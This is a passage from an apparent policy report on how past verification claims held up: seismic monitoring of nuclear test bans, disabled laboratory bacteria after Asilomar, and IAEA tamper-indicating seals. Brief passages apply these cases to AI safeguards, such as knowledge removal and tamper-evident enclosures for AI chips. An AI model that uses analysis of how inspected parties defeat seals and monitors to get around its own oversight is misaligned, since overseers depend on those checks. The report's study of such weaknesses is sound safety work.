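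A working group of seismologists convened by the Air Force concluded that what the experts had written about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The weaker signal explains part of this fourfold increase. A signal at 60 percent of its expected strength is about 0.2 magnitude units too low, and by the formula above, an explosion would need nearly twice the yield to make up the difference. The faint first motion presumably accounts for the rest of the increase.

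The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how senior officials responded to the new data on December 30. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, explained that the data mainly affected identification and barely changed what the system could detect. He also warned that further tests might move the estimates in either direction. The officials expected to be suspected of ulterior motives by the Soviets, and they decided to show the Soviets the data before announcing it at home. The United States issued its statement on January 5, 1959, four and a half months after the experts had finished.

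New measurements showed that the five-kiloton claim was too optimistic. The system worked only above 20 kilotons, so it could not support a ban on all tests. The government that had supplied the original data found the error quickly because it happened to be conducting more tests.

The officials drew different conclusions from the correction. President Eisenhower's science advisers thought that a "carefully-engineered modification" of the system, with more instruments, unmanned stations and better ways of recognizing earthquakes, could restore or even improve its performance. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, wanted to ban only tests that a control system could detect and identify, starting with those in the atmosphere.

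The Soviet delegation also questioned the new figures. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a later technical conference at which American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over the instruments, the theories and the handling of the data. The less capable seismographs were, the more inspections a ban would need, and inspections were what the Soviet government least wanted. By early 1963 it was offering two or three a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

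The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The science advisers had warned in 1958 that an atmospheric ban alone would probably do little to slow weapons development in the long run. They were right, as the superpowers moved their testing underground and continued to develop new warheads.

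Hardtack II contributed to this outcome by removing the agreed technical basis for a full ban, but the US military also had reasons to keep testing, and the Soviets distrusted foreign inspectors. The revised estimate became outdated as seismology improved. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about one kiloton, provided nobody tried to hide them.

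By then, seismologists disagreed mainly about concealment. They agreed that no government could hide a test above 10 kilotons, but their estimates of the smallest test that a good network could reliably catch ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. They differed over how much a tester could muffle an explosion and what inspections a treaty might allow.

### The 150-kiloton limit and the charge of cheating

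The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Any seismic network could detect explosions near that size, so the technical question was whether it could measure their yield accurately enough to check compliance.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismology did not determine the choice, since specialists considered all three limits easy to monitor from outside the Soviet Union. At the time, analysts could estimate a Soviet yield to within about a factor of two. The Nixon and Ford administrations judged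 this good enough because repeated testing above the limit would be detected and a single undetected violation would bring little military benefit.

Both governments began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. Almost at once, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviets rejected the complaint. The charge became public under President Reagan, whose administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

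The main cause of the high readings was the geology of Nevada. US analysts had derived their formula mostly from tests there, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits waves well, so the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal there. Researchers compared waves that pass through the deep rock with waves that travel near the surface and found a difference of about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two sites.

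This should have been expected. In 1965 the United States had set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island with similarly cold rock, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet readings needed a correction. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the size of a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. The table shows how this smaller correction affects the estimate for a Soviet test exactly at the legal limit, assuming a true difference between the sites of 0.35 units and a B of 0.8.

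| Correction applied | Error left in the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | about 410 kilotons |
| Half | 0.175 | about 250 kilotons |
| Full | 0 | 150 kilotons |

If only half the correction were applied, a government that tested at the limit would appear to exceed it by two-thirds. The panel's caution made sense for military planners, who lose more by underestimating an adversary than by overestimating one, but it made false accusations of treaty violations much more likely.

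Conservatives in Washington saw the correction as a way to explain away violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. Both sets took place at the same site, so the geology affected them equally. Either the later tests were around 300 kilotons, or the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the legal limit. The foundation thought the second possibility "strains credulity", given the Soviet record on other treaties and the large warheads the Soviet Union was deploying.

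The comparison was a sound way to show that the tests had grown, because an error common to both sets cancels out, but it could not show how large any test was. If the increase was as large as the foundation believed, later evidence favors the explanation it rejected.

Most of that evidence came from seismologists. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed neglect of the geology for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". A year later the Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Some scatter is inevitable, and if a country conducts many tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be above the limit. The office concluded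 that the pattern was what one would expect if the Soviet Union was observing the limit.

### What a factor of two means

The Reagan administration also argued that, whether or not the Soviets had cheated, the treaty could not be verified. A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American negotiators, told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300.

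Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or higher. A cheater cannot control whether the error makes a test look smaller or larger, and each further illegal test makes exposure more likely.

This reply covers only random error. A constant bias affects every test in the same way, so a government that knew about a bias in its favor could exploit it. The remedy is calibration, in which the two sides measure a few explosions by an independent method and adjust the formula for that site. The treaty provided for an exchange of yields from past tests, but only after ratification, and the United States was refusing to ratify partly because its estimates were uncertain. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets could supply false yields. That was a fair objection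 to exchanging reported yields, but not to calibration explosions that the other side could measure with its own instruments.

Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining several types of seismic wave. If Z methods have independent errors and the same uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. For example, three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. Most seismologists thought a factor of about 1.5 was already achievable for Soviet tests, and in Nevada, where the geology was known, combining three methods had reduced the factor to 1.33.

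The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismographs could be about as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and they would not require foreign crews at every test. CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because the crew has to know in advance where the explosion will occur.

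At a congressional hearing in June 1988, administration witnesses called the office's study "flawed". The House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked for their technical evidence but received none, and its chairman complained about this in an unusual foreword to the published transcript.

Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was largely a way to delay a complete ban on testing. They were hardly neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the office's study and Paine worked for an environmental group whose own seismologists had set up stations in the Soviet Union. But they quote a former Reagan defense official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they would help delay a ban.

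The same year, Soviet scientists traveled to Nevada to watch the Americans measure an American test. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the CORRTEX cables gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while Soviet seismographs thousands of kilometers away gave 140. US officials said the test was within the limit, though they had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt. The test probably was within the limit, since readings a few percent too high are well within the method's error.

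In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols. Each side could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and could measure tests above 50 kilotons with cables and seismographs on the other's territory. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) found these measures sufficient. By then US experts had lowered their estimates of past Soviet yields, and the committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. The record was consistent with full compliance or with "a few slight violations", for which the committee could see no clear military purpose.

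The committee nevertheless thought that the earlier uncertainty had justified asking for stricter protocols, and the protocols did provide data that critics of seismology had wanted. The Senate approved the treaty on September 25, 1990. The Soviet Union conducted its last test a month later, so the new measures had very little time to make a difference.

The original claim that distant seismographs could reveal any serious breach of the limit was true only with a correction for geology, which the government was slow to make. The administration's claim that seismology was inadequate was too pessimistic. This error lasted until about 1990, although the Longshot test had revealed the underlying problem 11 years before the limit took effect. Specialists inside and outside the government had tried to correct the error, but the officials who decided whether the treaty was verifiable worked for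 administrations that opposed further limits on testing.

### The global network and the dispute over small tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so its monitors have to look for even the smallest ones. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The CTBTO in Vienna, which will oversee the treaty, already runs a worldwide network of seismographs, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors, and radioactivity detectors. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

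The network's designers aimed to detect an unmuffled explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In a statement of February 6, the CTBTO (2026) put the current capability at about half a kiloton and noted that the network had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first of these, in 2006, was probably smaller than one kiloton. The design claim has therefore held so far, with some margin. However, North Korea's tests were not a demanding trial, because the country used one site and announced them.

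How well detection works also varies by place. At known test sites, seismologists can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier explosions. This technique may reveal new explosions of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 report by two specialists at a US weapons laboratory, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

The current dispute concerns events of roughly that size. In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had muffled its explosions to hide them. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

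The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged explosion. On February 17 another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged explosion and a magnitude of 2.75. Arise TV's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that Yeaw ruled out mining or an earthquake as the cause and described "a singular explosion".

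In a second, more detailed statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) was more cautious. It said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometers apart, which does not fit well with a single explosion, although locations for such faint signals are imprecise. One station in Kazakhstan recorded the signals, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

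Independent analysts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site at the time of the alleged test. The signal's pattern could be consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence". CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

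The allegation depends heavily on muffling, since an unmuffled explosion of several hundred tons would have produced a much stronger signal. Scientists have argued about muffling since 1959. A National Academies panel concluded in 2012 that it could greatly reduce a signal but worked less well in hard rock, where China carried out its known tests at Lop Nur. The panel also thought that a government would struggle to predict how much its signal would shrink. These limits make the American account less likely but do not rule it out. China has also weakened its own case. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, the State Department reported in 2020 that China had been blocking the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors on its territory.

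The public evidence is not enough to determine whether China tested a weapon that day. The answer doesn't affect the network's design claim, which never covered events this small, but it matters for a treaty that bans explosions of any size. Liang notes that tests under 100 tons could still help a government check the safety of its warheads or develop simple low-yield weapons.

The United States and the CTBTO have both since worked on the gap. On September 30, 2026, the US government set off a conventional underground explosion to improve detection of low-yield tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the kind of muffled testing that Washington attributes to China.

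In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). A real inspection at Lop Nur might resolve a dispute like this one, but the CTBTO has no right to conduct one until the treaty enters into force.

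## Disabled laboratory bacteria for recombinant DNA

The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 feared that bacteria carrying genes from other species might escape from a laboratory and spread. Nobody had observed this happening, so they had no real cases against which to check their claims, whereas seismologists had hundreds of explosions. One of their safeguards was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. As far as anyone can tell, these bacteria never caused the harm the biologists feared, but it is harder to say how much the safeguard contributed to that outcome.

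### The fear of an escaped gene

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. To copy a gene, they attach it to a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in many bacteria), and put the vector into a host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too. The usual host in the 1970s was *Escherichia coli*, which geneticists had studied for decades. Other strains of the species live in the human gut.

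*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its 1976 guidelines, traces the alarm over recombinant DNA to an experiment planned at Stanford in 1971. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that the host was "a bug that grows in your gut", and Berg postponed putting the hybrid into the bacteria. The evidence on SV40 itself was fairly reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine, and researchers had seen no change in cancer rates among the millions of people who received that vaccine.

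By 1973, new enzymes let researchers cut and join DNA from almost any source. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to vectors. The committee had no evidence of harm but worried that altered *E. coli* might pass new genes to other gut bacteria.

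About 150 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how to resume the experiments they had paused. This was difficult because those experiments were the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on designing hosts and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but it offered a way to restart the research. A group of virus specialists worked late that night to sketch a safer vector.

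The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* ranked these biological barriers above physical ones such as filters and airlocks. The organizers expected special strains to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They also admitted knowing little about how laboratory bacteria fare in the outside world, and wrote that researchers must rigorously test "disarmed" strains before relying on them. Four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

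### How NIH graded the barriers

NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own guidelines on June 23, 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their containment levels. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility with the tightest controls. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3.

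EK1 meant the existing strain *E. coli* K-12 used with existing vectors. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and laboratories had grown it ever since. NIH considered it a moderate barrier because it does not usually settle in the bowel. But it survives the journey through the gut and might pass its plasmids to the bacteria that live there, so NIH required plasmids that could not promote their own transfer.

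For EK2, developers had to modify the host, the vector or both, and show in laboratory tests that a gene on the vector would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times. For EK3, they also had to confirm the result in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. The NIH director certified systems at both levels after an advisory committee examined the data.

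NIH then matched both kinds of containment to the estimated hazard. The table shows some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA and may copy unknown genes.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
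| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Researchers could therefore use a better-certified bacterium instead of a more expensive laboratory. But by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so anyone doing shotgun experiments with primate DNA needed one of the few P4 facilities. NIH banned some experiments regardless of containment, including the transfer of genes for botulinum toxin, because the consequences of a failure would be too serious.

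The EK2 limit gave strong protection against small accidents. If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria, a survival rate of one in 100 million would leave one survivor in every 100,000 such accidents. But a ten-liter culture can hold about ten trillion bacteria, and if all of them escaped, about 100,000 would survive at the same rate. NIH limited cultures of recombinant bacteria known to make harmful products to ten liters, though its committee could grant exceptions.

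The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only NIH-funded researchers, and other federal agencies later agreed to adopt them. Congress considered extending them to private industry but never did. In the draft environmental impact statement for its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH wrote that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there had been so little experience with the experiments.

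### The strain built for safety

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was one of the more cautious people at Asilomar. After Berg's committee called for a pause in 1974, Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo promising to stop some of his experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions. He then developed a disabled form of K-12, which he named chi-1776 for the American bicentennial.

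*Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of ways to contain engineered organisms, describes chi-1776 as the first *E. coli* strain made safer by depending on nutrients it cannot produce. It needed diaminopimelic acid, which bacteria use in their cell walls, and thymine or thymidine, which they use to make DNA. It was also highly sensitive to bile. According to *Safety by design*, a review of biosafety in synthetic genomics, these weaknesses left it unable to colonize a mammal's gut even without competition from other microbes.

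A bacterium can regain a lost ability through a chance mutation. To guard against this, Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends using deleted genes or two separate mutations for the same function where possible, so that a single change would be unlikely to undo the protection.

NIH had certified chi-1776 at EK2 with two plasmids by January 1977. Curtiss, the applicant, belonged to the committee that evaluated applications. A press clipping filed with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, reports that the drug company Abbott planned to use Curtiss's "specially crippled strain" in some of its first experiments.

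The features that made the strain safe also made it hard to work with. It was designed to die easily, and researchers had to supply the nutrients it could not make. *Safety by design* reports that users eventually switched to strains that were easier to handle. Once NIH stopped requiring disabled strains for most K-12 work, researchers had little reason to keep using them.

### Why NIH eased the rules

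In June 1977, specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. According to Fredrickson, scientists did not rule out a serious risk of K-12 becoming a dangerous gut pathogen until then. K-12 lacks several abilities that a bacterium needs to thrive in the gut, and a fragment of foreign DNA was unlikely to supply them all. Researchers had already tried and failed to make K-12 resemble its disease-causing relatives through conventional genetics. Unaltered bacteria also tended to outcompete altered ones.

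Some of this evidence was already available at Asilomar. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British experts on gut bacteria, presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. A working group's report also contained relevant calculations, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. When Anderson asked the group's members which of them had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. This inexperience probably contributed to the early overestimate of the risk, since most of the people judging it were experts on genes rather than infection.

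Curtiss changed his mind as well. According to the National Library of Medicine's description of a letter by Curtiss (1977), he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules. Several scientists who had asked for the pause in 1974 now said they had exaggerated the danger and opposed proposals in Congress to regulate the research.

NIH virologists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested one of the feared cases. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in newborn rodents, into laboratory *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria did not infect the mice, but some forms of the recombinant DNA did when the researchers injected them. Supporters of looser rules emphasized the first result, and critics emphasized the second.

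NIH greatly reduced the containment requirements for K-12 in January 1979. The National Library of Medicine's introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the change to a growing realization that these experiments did not pose the dangers once feared. In September the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work from the guidelines. Fredrickson preferred to keep a basic containment requirement and simplify the paperwork. Most K-12 experiments are exempt today, according to a fact sheet from the University of Utah, but conditions meant to stop the bacteria from passing on their genes still apply.

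### The critics' case

Some critics objected to who was making the decisions. At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People issued a statement, signed by bacterial geneticists among others, that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The signatories wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. NIH also funded much of the research it regulated, a conflict of interest similar to the NNSA's over reactor fuel.

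Others thought the choice of host was reckless. A submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) warned of *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts" and proposed collecting more insulin from slaughtered pigs instead. The worry about using a gut bacterium was reasonable, and NIH urged researchers to develop other hosts. But the worry applied much less to K-12 than to the strains that live in people.

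The most serious technical objections came in 1979 from a member of NIH's advisory committee who opposed the exemption. Stuart Levy had found that disabled strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than predicted, and Curtiss had told NIH about this. Other studies found *E. coli* surviving longer than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. Nobody had tested whether disabled strains could pass genes to the anaerobes that make up most gut bacteria. The committee member concluded that the hazards looked no smaller than they had in 1976 and that scientists were pressing NIH to drop the rules for their own convenience.

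Levy's result counts against the more confident predictions about disabled strains. It also exposes a weakness in the certification, because NIH had certified chi-1776 on laboratory data and reserved tests in humans or other primates for EK3, a level nobody had applied for by early 1977. The result is weaker evidence against relaxing the rules, because bacteria can survive the gut without settling there, and the argument for relaxation was mainly that K-12 would do little harm even if some of it survived.

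### How much the safeguard contributed

After the changes of 1979, laboratories did a great deal of work with ordinary K-12 and much less containment. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hypothetical hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in the 15 or so years since. This suggests that the extra disabling was unnecessary for most of the work. If laboratories had used only chi-1776 and nothing had gone wrong, nobody could have known whether the disabled strain had prevented harm or there had been no harm to prevent.

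NIH's decision is also an exception to Herley's pattern, in which officials keep adding precautions and have no grounds for removing any. NIH could remove this precaution because biologists understood why K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. A lack of accidents would not have been enough on its own.

The basic claim, that K-12 with suitable vectors was unlikely to spread recombinant DNA after a laboratory accident, has therefore held. There is less evidence for chi-1776 itself, because researchers abandoned it before it had a long record. The belief that most experiments needed such a strain was too pessimistic, and it lasted about three years from the first guidelines. As a result, some researchers had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. The Asilomar organizers had written in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, and NIH deliberately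 set the initial requirements high and promised to review them at least once a year.

The good record covers only what researchers actually did. It is not evidence that the experiments NIH banned would have been safe.

The record also covers accidents, not attacks. The threat model was a careless or unlucky researcher, not someone trying to get around the barriers, and NIH's assessment of ordinary K-12 assumed that an accident would release a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If physical and biological containment fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of two small probabilities.

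That calculation changes with an adversary, who looks for the easiest route. Someone who wanted to cause harm could choose an organism that nobody had disabled, and no improvement to chi-1776 would have prevented that. NIH listed "possible deliberate misuse" as a separate issue in its 1976 impact statement. The success of K-12 is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard such as removing dangerous biological knowledge from an AI model would withstand deliberate attempts to undo it.

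The guidelines also depended on researchers' cooperation. NIH gave each project's lead scientist primary responsibility for assessing hazards, training staff and reporting accidents. This was sensible for researchers who had good reason to keep their bacteria contained, but it would have done little to stop one who wanted to release them.

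## Tamper-indicating seals in nuclear safeguards

Unlike NIH, which could count on most researchers to want their own bacteria contained, the IAEA has to check on governments that may want to cheat. Its inspectors are away from most sites for most of the year, so they rely partly on seals, small devices that are supposed to show whether anyone has opened a container. In the 1990s a team at Los Alamos began trying to get past seals undetected, and it succeeded with every one it studied. How much this matters for nuclear inspections depends on who is trying to fool the inspectors and what else the inspectors can check.

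### What a seal does

A seal shows that somebody got in, but unlike a lock, it doesn't keep people out or slow them down. Anyone can cut the wire on the IAEA's most common seal, though the cut wire would reveal the intrusion. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to get in and leave the seal, or a replacement, in a state that passes the next inspection.

The IAEA needs seals because it has too few inspectors to watch every site. Its *Nuclear Verification* reports 14,066 days of verification in the field in 2022 across 1,353 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over ten days per location. The agency concentrates on the most sensitive material, so inspectors probably spend less time than that at many locations.

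An inspector may measure the uranium in a cask and then seal it. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains that the next check may come years later. If the seal is intact, the inspector can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors also seal hatches, important plant equipment and the agency's own instruments. According to the IAEA, they verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

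Since the 1960s, the standard device has been a metal seal about the size of a coin. A photograph from August 1967 shows an inspector fixing an IAEA seal to a valve at a plant in West Valley, New York, when the agency first inspected the processing of spent fuel from a power reactor. To close the seal's wire loop, the inspector snaps a copper cap onto a base. Each seal has a number, and the inside surfaces of the cap and base have unique markings that inspectors record beforehand.

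On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff check that it is genuine and undamaged. The final result of the check therefore comes only after the inspector has left the country.

The IAEA says that if a seal passes these checks, "the inspector knows that the material has not been touched". The agency attaches no probability to this detection claim and does not specify the adversary. A seal that would reveal tampering by a curious employee might not reveal tampering by a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

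### The Los Alamos and Argonne tests

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) was the first broad assessment by Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos. It covered 79 seals that work without electrical power, some of which were in use or under consideration for guarding nuclear material or monitoring weapons agreements. The team defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods.

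By 1997, researchers had tested 94 seals, ranging from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices, with funding from government agencies and private companies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997), an entry was successful if the team got in and left either the resealed original or a counterfeit, with no detectable sign of tampering. The team did this 132 times, taking between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes.

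The team kept adding seals, and Johnston later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported on 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. Argonne's 2008 web page *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gives the total as 244. About 19 percent of these, or roughly 46 seals, played a role in nuclear safeguards, and more than half were used for critical purposes. The table summarizes the results. Its counts overlap, so adding them together would count some seals more than once.

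| Year | Seals tested | Seals defeated | Successful attacks | Cost as a guide to security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 79 | all | not given | not a good predictor |
| 1997 | 94 | all | 132 | less than 1 second of extra defeat time per extra dollar |
| 2002 | 198 | all | 289 | poor correlation |
| 2008 | 244 | all | 393 | about 0.3 seconds of extra defeat time per extra dollar |

In the 2008 data, the correlation between a seal's unit price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, although prices varied by a factor of 10,000 and the researchers had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat. Price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time. On average, spending another $100 on a seal would have added less than half a minute. The correlation between more advanced technology and defeat time was only slightly higher, at 0.19.

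For 60 percent of the attacks, the team knew of a simple and inexpensive countermeasure, and for another 27 percent it knew of one that was feasible but harder or more costly. Most of the simple fixes changed how people install and inspect seals, not the seals themselves. Inspectors do better if they know which attacks are likely and have seen examples of tampered seals. But in 2002, Johnston and colleagues wrote that users almost never made even the simple changes.

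### What the tests can and cannot show

The results are consistent across 13 years and a wide variety of seals, so a few bad products are unlikely to explain them. But the test conditions favored the attacker. The Argonne figures are for one person who had practiced the attack thoroughly, and they include only the time spent at the container. The four minutes exclude the months someone might need to obtain sample seals and work out a method.

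That preparation is a real obstacle for a shop thief, but less of one for a government that keeps the sealed containers on its own territory for years. The attacker in the tests also worked alone with simple tools, so in this respect the results understate what a government could do.

The team tested seals apart from the cameras, guards and accounting that normally surround them. An attack that takes four minutes on a bench may be much harder in a storage hall under video surveillance. Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned in 1997 that a defeated seal does not automatically mean the whole security program has failed.

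It is also unclear how many of the defeated seals would have passed the IAEA's examination. The agency's metal seals go back to a laboratory in Vienna, where the check is more demanding than a glance in the field. The Los Alamos team did not single out commercial products, and its totals do not show which seals the IAEA used. The closest evidence is from *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005), which reports testing at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world and defeating all of them quickly. It would be surprising if the agency's most common seal had been the only one to resist defeat, but the published totals do not rule that out.

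Johnston's team thinks the basic design of seals is at fault. A conventional seal must preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, but it may meanwhile be held by the party with the most reason to destroy that evidence. The team proposes instead a seal that stores secret information and erases it as soon as someone gets in. The inspector checks for the secret, and an intruder who copies the seal does not know what information to put in it.

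By 2005 the team had built a working prototype from less than $8 worth of parts. The paper describing the prototype reports no attempt by outsiders to defeat it, and the team's own success in defeating other people's seals suggests that such a test would be worth doing. Having a rival design gave the team some interest in finding fault with existing seals, but that does not explain away hundreds of successful attacks.

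### When the suspect owns the building

Most security equipment protects a place for its owner. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, argue that treaty monitoring equipment must instead guard against the owner, and that officials had not thought hard enough about the consequences. The table shows some of the differences they describe between domestic and international safeguards.

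| | Guarding one's own nuclear store | Monitoring a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site and the material | The defender | The inspected state |
| Likely adversary | A thief, a terrorist group or a disloyal employee | A government |
| Role of the site's staff | They help the defender | They may help the government cheat |
| The adversary's access | None, or limited and watched | Constant and often unsupervised |
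| Time before anyone responds | Seconds or minutes | Often months |
| Risk to a person who is caught | Injury, prison or death | Usually slight |

Johnston and Maerli estimate that a government can command between a million and a billion times the people and money available to an individual or small group. That range is too wide to take literally, but a country with a nuclear industry certainly has engineers who could study a seal for as long as they liked. It can also insist on understanding any equipment that inspectors bring into its plants, because of legitimate worries about safety and spying. Designers therefore cannot count on keeping secret how a seal works.

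This problem would have been smaller under the 1946 control plan, because an international authority would have owned the dangerous plants, but the IAEA owns none of the plants it inspects. The same problem would arise with tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips in a data center owned by the party under inspection.

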